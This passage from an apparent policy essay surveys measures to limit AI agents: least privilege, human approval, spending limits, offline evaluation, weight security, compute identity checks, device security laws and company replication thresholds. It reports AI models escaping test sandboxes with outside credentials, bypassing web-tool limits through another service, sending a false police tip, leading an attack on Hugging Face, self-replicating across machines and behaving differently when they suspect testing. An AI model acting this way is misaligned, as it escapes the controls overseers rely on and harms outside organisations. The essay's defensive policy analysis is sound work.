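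Vermeer's paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, with which defenders have the most experience. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that repairing flaws, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen credentials and dividing networks into separate parts would still block an adaptive worm's routes. These measures don't require a worldwide shutdown, and each one shortens the life of existing copies or makes new ones harder to create.

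## Ways to limit access

Repairing flaws and isolating infected machines help after copies have begun to spread. Companies and governments can also act earlier by restricting what an agent can reach, who can get a model's weights, and who can get the computers to run them.

### Permissions, approvals and spending limits

A firm could let its bookkeeping agent read one folder of invoices, draft emails without sending them, and pay only suppliers already on file. Security specialists call this least privilege, meaning each program gets only the access its task requires. The table compares it with three other measures.

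| Measure | Harm it reduces | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Hijacking by outsiders, and agents that exceed their instructions | Users who set the permissions themselves |
| Human approval of consequential actions | The agent's mistakes, and hijacking if the person reads carefully | Malicious users, who will approve |
| Spending limits | The size of a loss from hijacking or error | Users who can raise the limit or open another account |
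| No internet connection | Theft of data, and break-ins at other organisations | Users who run agents on their own machines |

A firm can impose these limits on a dishonest employee who uses its agent, but a criminal who runs ARTEX with an open-weight model can leave them out. The limits therefore protect better against hijacking and accidents than against determined misuse.

Human approval works better when the agent rarely has to ask for it. If an agent makes 200 payments a month and needs approval only for the five that go to new accounts, a bookkeeper has time to check those five properly. This would catch an account number that an attacker had slipped in, but not a second payment of the same bill to an existing supplier.

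A spending limit caps the loss. If the agent can spend at most *c* dollars a day and the firm takes *t* days to notice a problem, the agent can lose no more than *c* × *t*. With a daily limit of $50 and a weekly check of the account, that is $350. The limit has to apply to total daily spending, not just to each transfer, because an agent can split a payment into smaller ones, as Llama did in the simulated bank. The bank or the harness has to enforce the limit.

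Spending limits don't prevent harm that requires no payment from the account. An agent limited to $50 can still send a customer list to outsiders or use a hijacked server.

### Taking agents offline

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused jobs on its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Virtualization Review (2026). It restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. In August, some were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

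Many of the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection in July either, but the agents got online through Artifactory. OpenAI says it built its new controls so that a break-in at one job or supporting service does not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. Horatau had criticised the company for leaving out this second barrier.

OpenAI set out its current arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop still depends on somebody giving the order, and OpenAI's staff did not give one after the alarm on 27 June.

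Anthropic's July incidents happened because test environments were online by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection leads to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
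- Testers verify this set-up before every evaluation and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first.
- They confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.

The last rule matters because falsely telling the models in July that they were offline may have made it easier for some of them to dismiss evidence of a real connection.

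In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding cases such as the false police tip. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Narrower restrictions had sometimes failed, and according to Search Engine Journal, several models got around a limit on their web tools by going through another public service.

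Newer models try to leave their sandboxes less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than most earlier models that it was being tested, so it might behave differently outside tests.

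Running tests offline protects other organisations from a developer's experiments. It doesn't affect the agents that customers run, many of which need the internet to be useful. It also gives the developer less evidence about how its models behave on real websites.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it without the developer knowing. Securing the weights reduces this misuse and would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

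Since April 2026, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to move several terabytes of weights out. OpenAI is also tightening access to its weights, and it quarantined the weights of the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

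Insiders are harder to stop because some of them need access to do their jobs. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the level of protection it requires for its more dangerous models. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change added other sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state to that exclusion.

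A rival can copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Only limits on who can use the model, and how much, can reduce distillation.

### One model on two sets of terms

Developers can also keep the weights private and restrict who may use the model. For example, Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

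Fable's filters block most biology research, as well as high-risk security work such as penetration testing and writing attack code. They are meant to stop malicious users, particularly those who could not pass a check of their identity and work. They can't stop someone who steals a verified customer's credentials, and attackers have already run whole campaigns on stolen API keys.

The terms can also loosen under commercial pressure. When Anthropic launched version 5 of Mythos and Fable in June, it said it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Business customers disliked this, and in August OpenAI announced a policy of keeping no data. In November Anthropic began letting business customers store the records on their own servers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

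### Models that anyone can download

Theft protection and restricted release do not limit access to an open-weight model that is already public, because anyone can download the weights and run them without an account. Users can also train away the model's refusals. Renting hardware for Qwen3.6 27B, the model that copied itself across four machines, costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

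The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this limit. Developers who sign it have to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. They don't have to protect a model at all if anyone can download a more capable one.

Restrictions on closed models therefore give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months on security tasks, the public could have an open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5.2 between March and September 2027.

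### Identity checks for computing power

If cloud companies had to verify every customer, a self-funding agent would need a human helper, a stolen identity or a provider that ignored the rules. Identity checks would also help police trace anyone who launched such an agent.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. According to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, the rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

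The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the second, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Even if it had, its reporting duty would have applied to training, while a replicating system only has to run an existing model.

In November 2026 the department issued a different rule on remote access to computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other restricted countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

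This rule does little about self-replication. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, while Qwen3.6 27B needs only one, and even a botnet the size of Kimwolf would match only about 40 of them. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a rogue agent has no headquarters.

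The rule still sets a precedent. The department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the new approach survives, a later rule could set a lower threshold or require checks on more customers. Checks on people who rent a single processor would cover a huge number of students, researchers and small businesses, but would still miss an AI system that hijacks its hardware.

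### Security rules for connected devices

Separate laws address hijacked hardware. Since April 2024, the UK has banned manufacturers from selling consumer devices with a shared or easily guessed default password. Manufacturers also have to provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though they can choose the period.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to build in secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and to supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but the main requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. Narrower EU security rules have covered many wireless devices since August 2025.

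These laws could reduce the number of machines available to a botnet, whether a person or an AI system runs it. The simulated devices in Zhou and Freeman's test accepted connections without a login, which the EU's requirements should prevent. But Zhou and Freeman expect small models to be able to replicate on such devices by about a year before the full requirements take effect. Amodei's forecast of what a swarm of agents could do is also for a time before then.

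Most devices already in homes will stay as they are until their owners replace them. The rules are also hard to enforce against sellers of cheap, unbranded television boxes. Data centres have graphics processors that could run much better models, and the protection of those processors depends on the operator's security practices.

### Tool access in EU law

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and protecting their weights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers what a model can do in tests, including its autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

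A model's set of tools can change after release. Its developer supplies some, but customers can add others, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A regulator who assesses a model on the day of its release may therefore see much less access than the model will have a year later.

The code of practice deals with this more directly, listing access to tools, computing power and physical systems among the sources of systemic risk, along with the amount of human oversight and the way a developer releases its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined. These provisions can make developers examine a new connection before they offer it, but they don't bind a criminal who builds their own harness.

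The code also lists self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model, but several companies have given it less prominence in their own policies.

### Replication thresholds in company policies

Large AI developers publish policies that set capability thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards before it goes further. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only if it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Three companies' policies once included a threshold for self-replication.

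| Company | Original treatment of replication | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trigger for ASL-3 safeguards | A "checkpoint" that did not require them from October 2024; gone from the ASL-3 thresholds in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tracked as a risk that could hold up a release | A research category since April 2025, with no effect on releases |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that could acquire resources and sustain copies on rented hardware, from May 2024 | No separate threshold since February 2025 |

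Anthropic's policy has changed in other ways too. The first version committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, are organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its own after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

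Palisade's study notes that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules while models' scores on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests were rising steeply. Thresholds offer little protection if companies remove them before models reach them.

METR, whose staff did much to make replication a standard test, argues for putting general autonomy first because testing it can give early warning of several dangers at once. A model must be able to do long, varied work without help before it can sustain copies of itself, and it needs the same ability for other dangerous activities, such as automating AI research.

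Palisade's results partly support METR, because Claude's gains came mainly from a general skill, installing large software without getting stuck. Other thresholds also cover some of the same capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, so it needed stronger safeguards.

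METR's argument is a good reason to change which tests come first, but a weaker reason to have no rule about replication, because a test of general autonomy protects nobody unless the company has decided what to do when a model passes. The companies could measure autonomy first and still commit to stronger security for weights if a model can sustain copies of itself. That commitment would cover only their own models, and for now the models that can most easily copy themselves are public.

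### What the restrictions cost

Agents are useful because of their access. A bookkeeping agent that can't read the inbox or make payments can only draft text for someone else to use. Each approval also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so firms will be tempted to remove the checks that interrupt them most.

Restrictions have also slowed developers' own work. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" to its frontier research, and in August its largest planned training run of one type was still on hold. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. Rivals that take fewer precautions avoid these setbacks.

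Limits on models with strong hacking skills also affect the people who repair flaws. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser. A security firm reported that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. An organisation without access to Mythos might not find those bugs before an attacker does.

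Filters that block attackers also block some defenders, because both groups start by looking for security flaws. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the requests the older filter blocked were probably harmless.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this drawback by widening access in stages. It first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, by August it had added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Business customers can use Mythos in Claude Security without joining the verification programme. They can use the model to find flaws, but with a narrower set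 of tools, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge each customer's intentions as closely.

This approach reaches organisations that already maintain their software. Owners of the neglected systems that ARTEX exploits are probably the least likely to apply for a better model or pay for a scanner.
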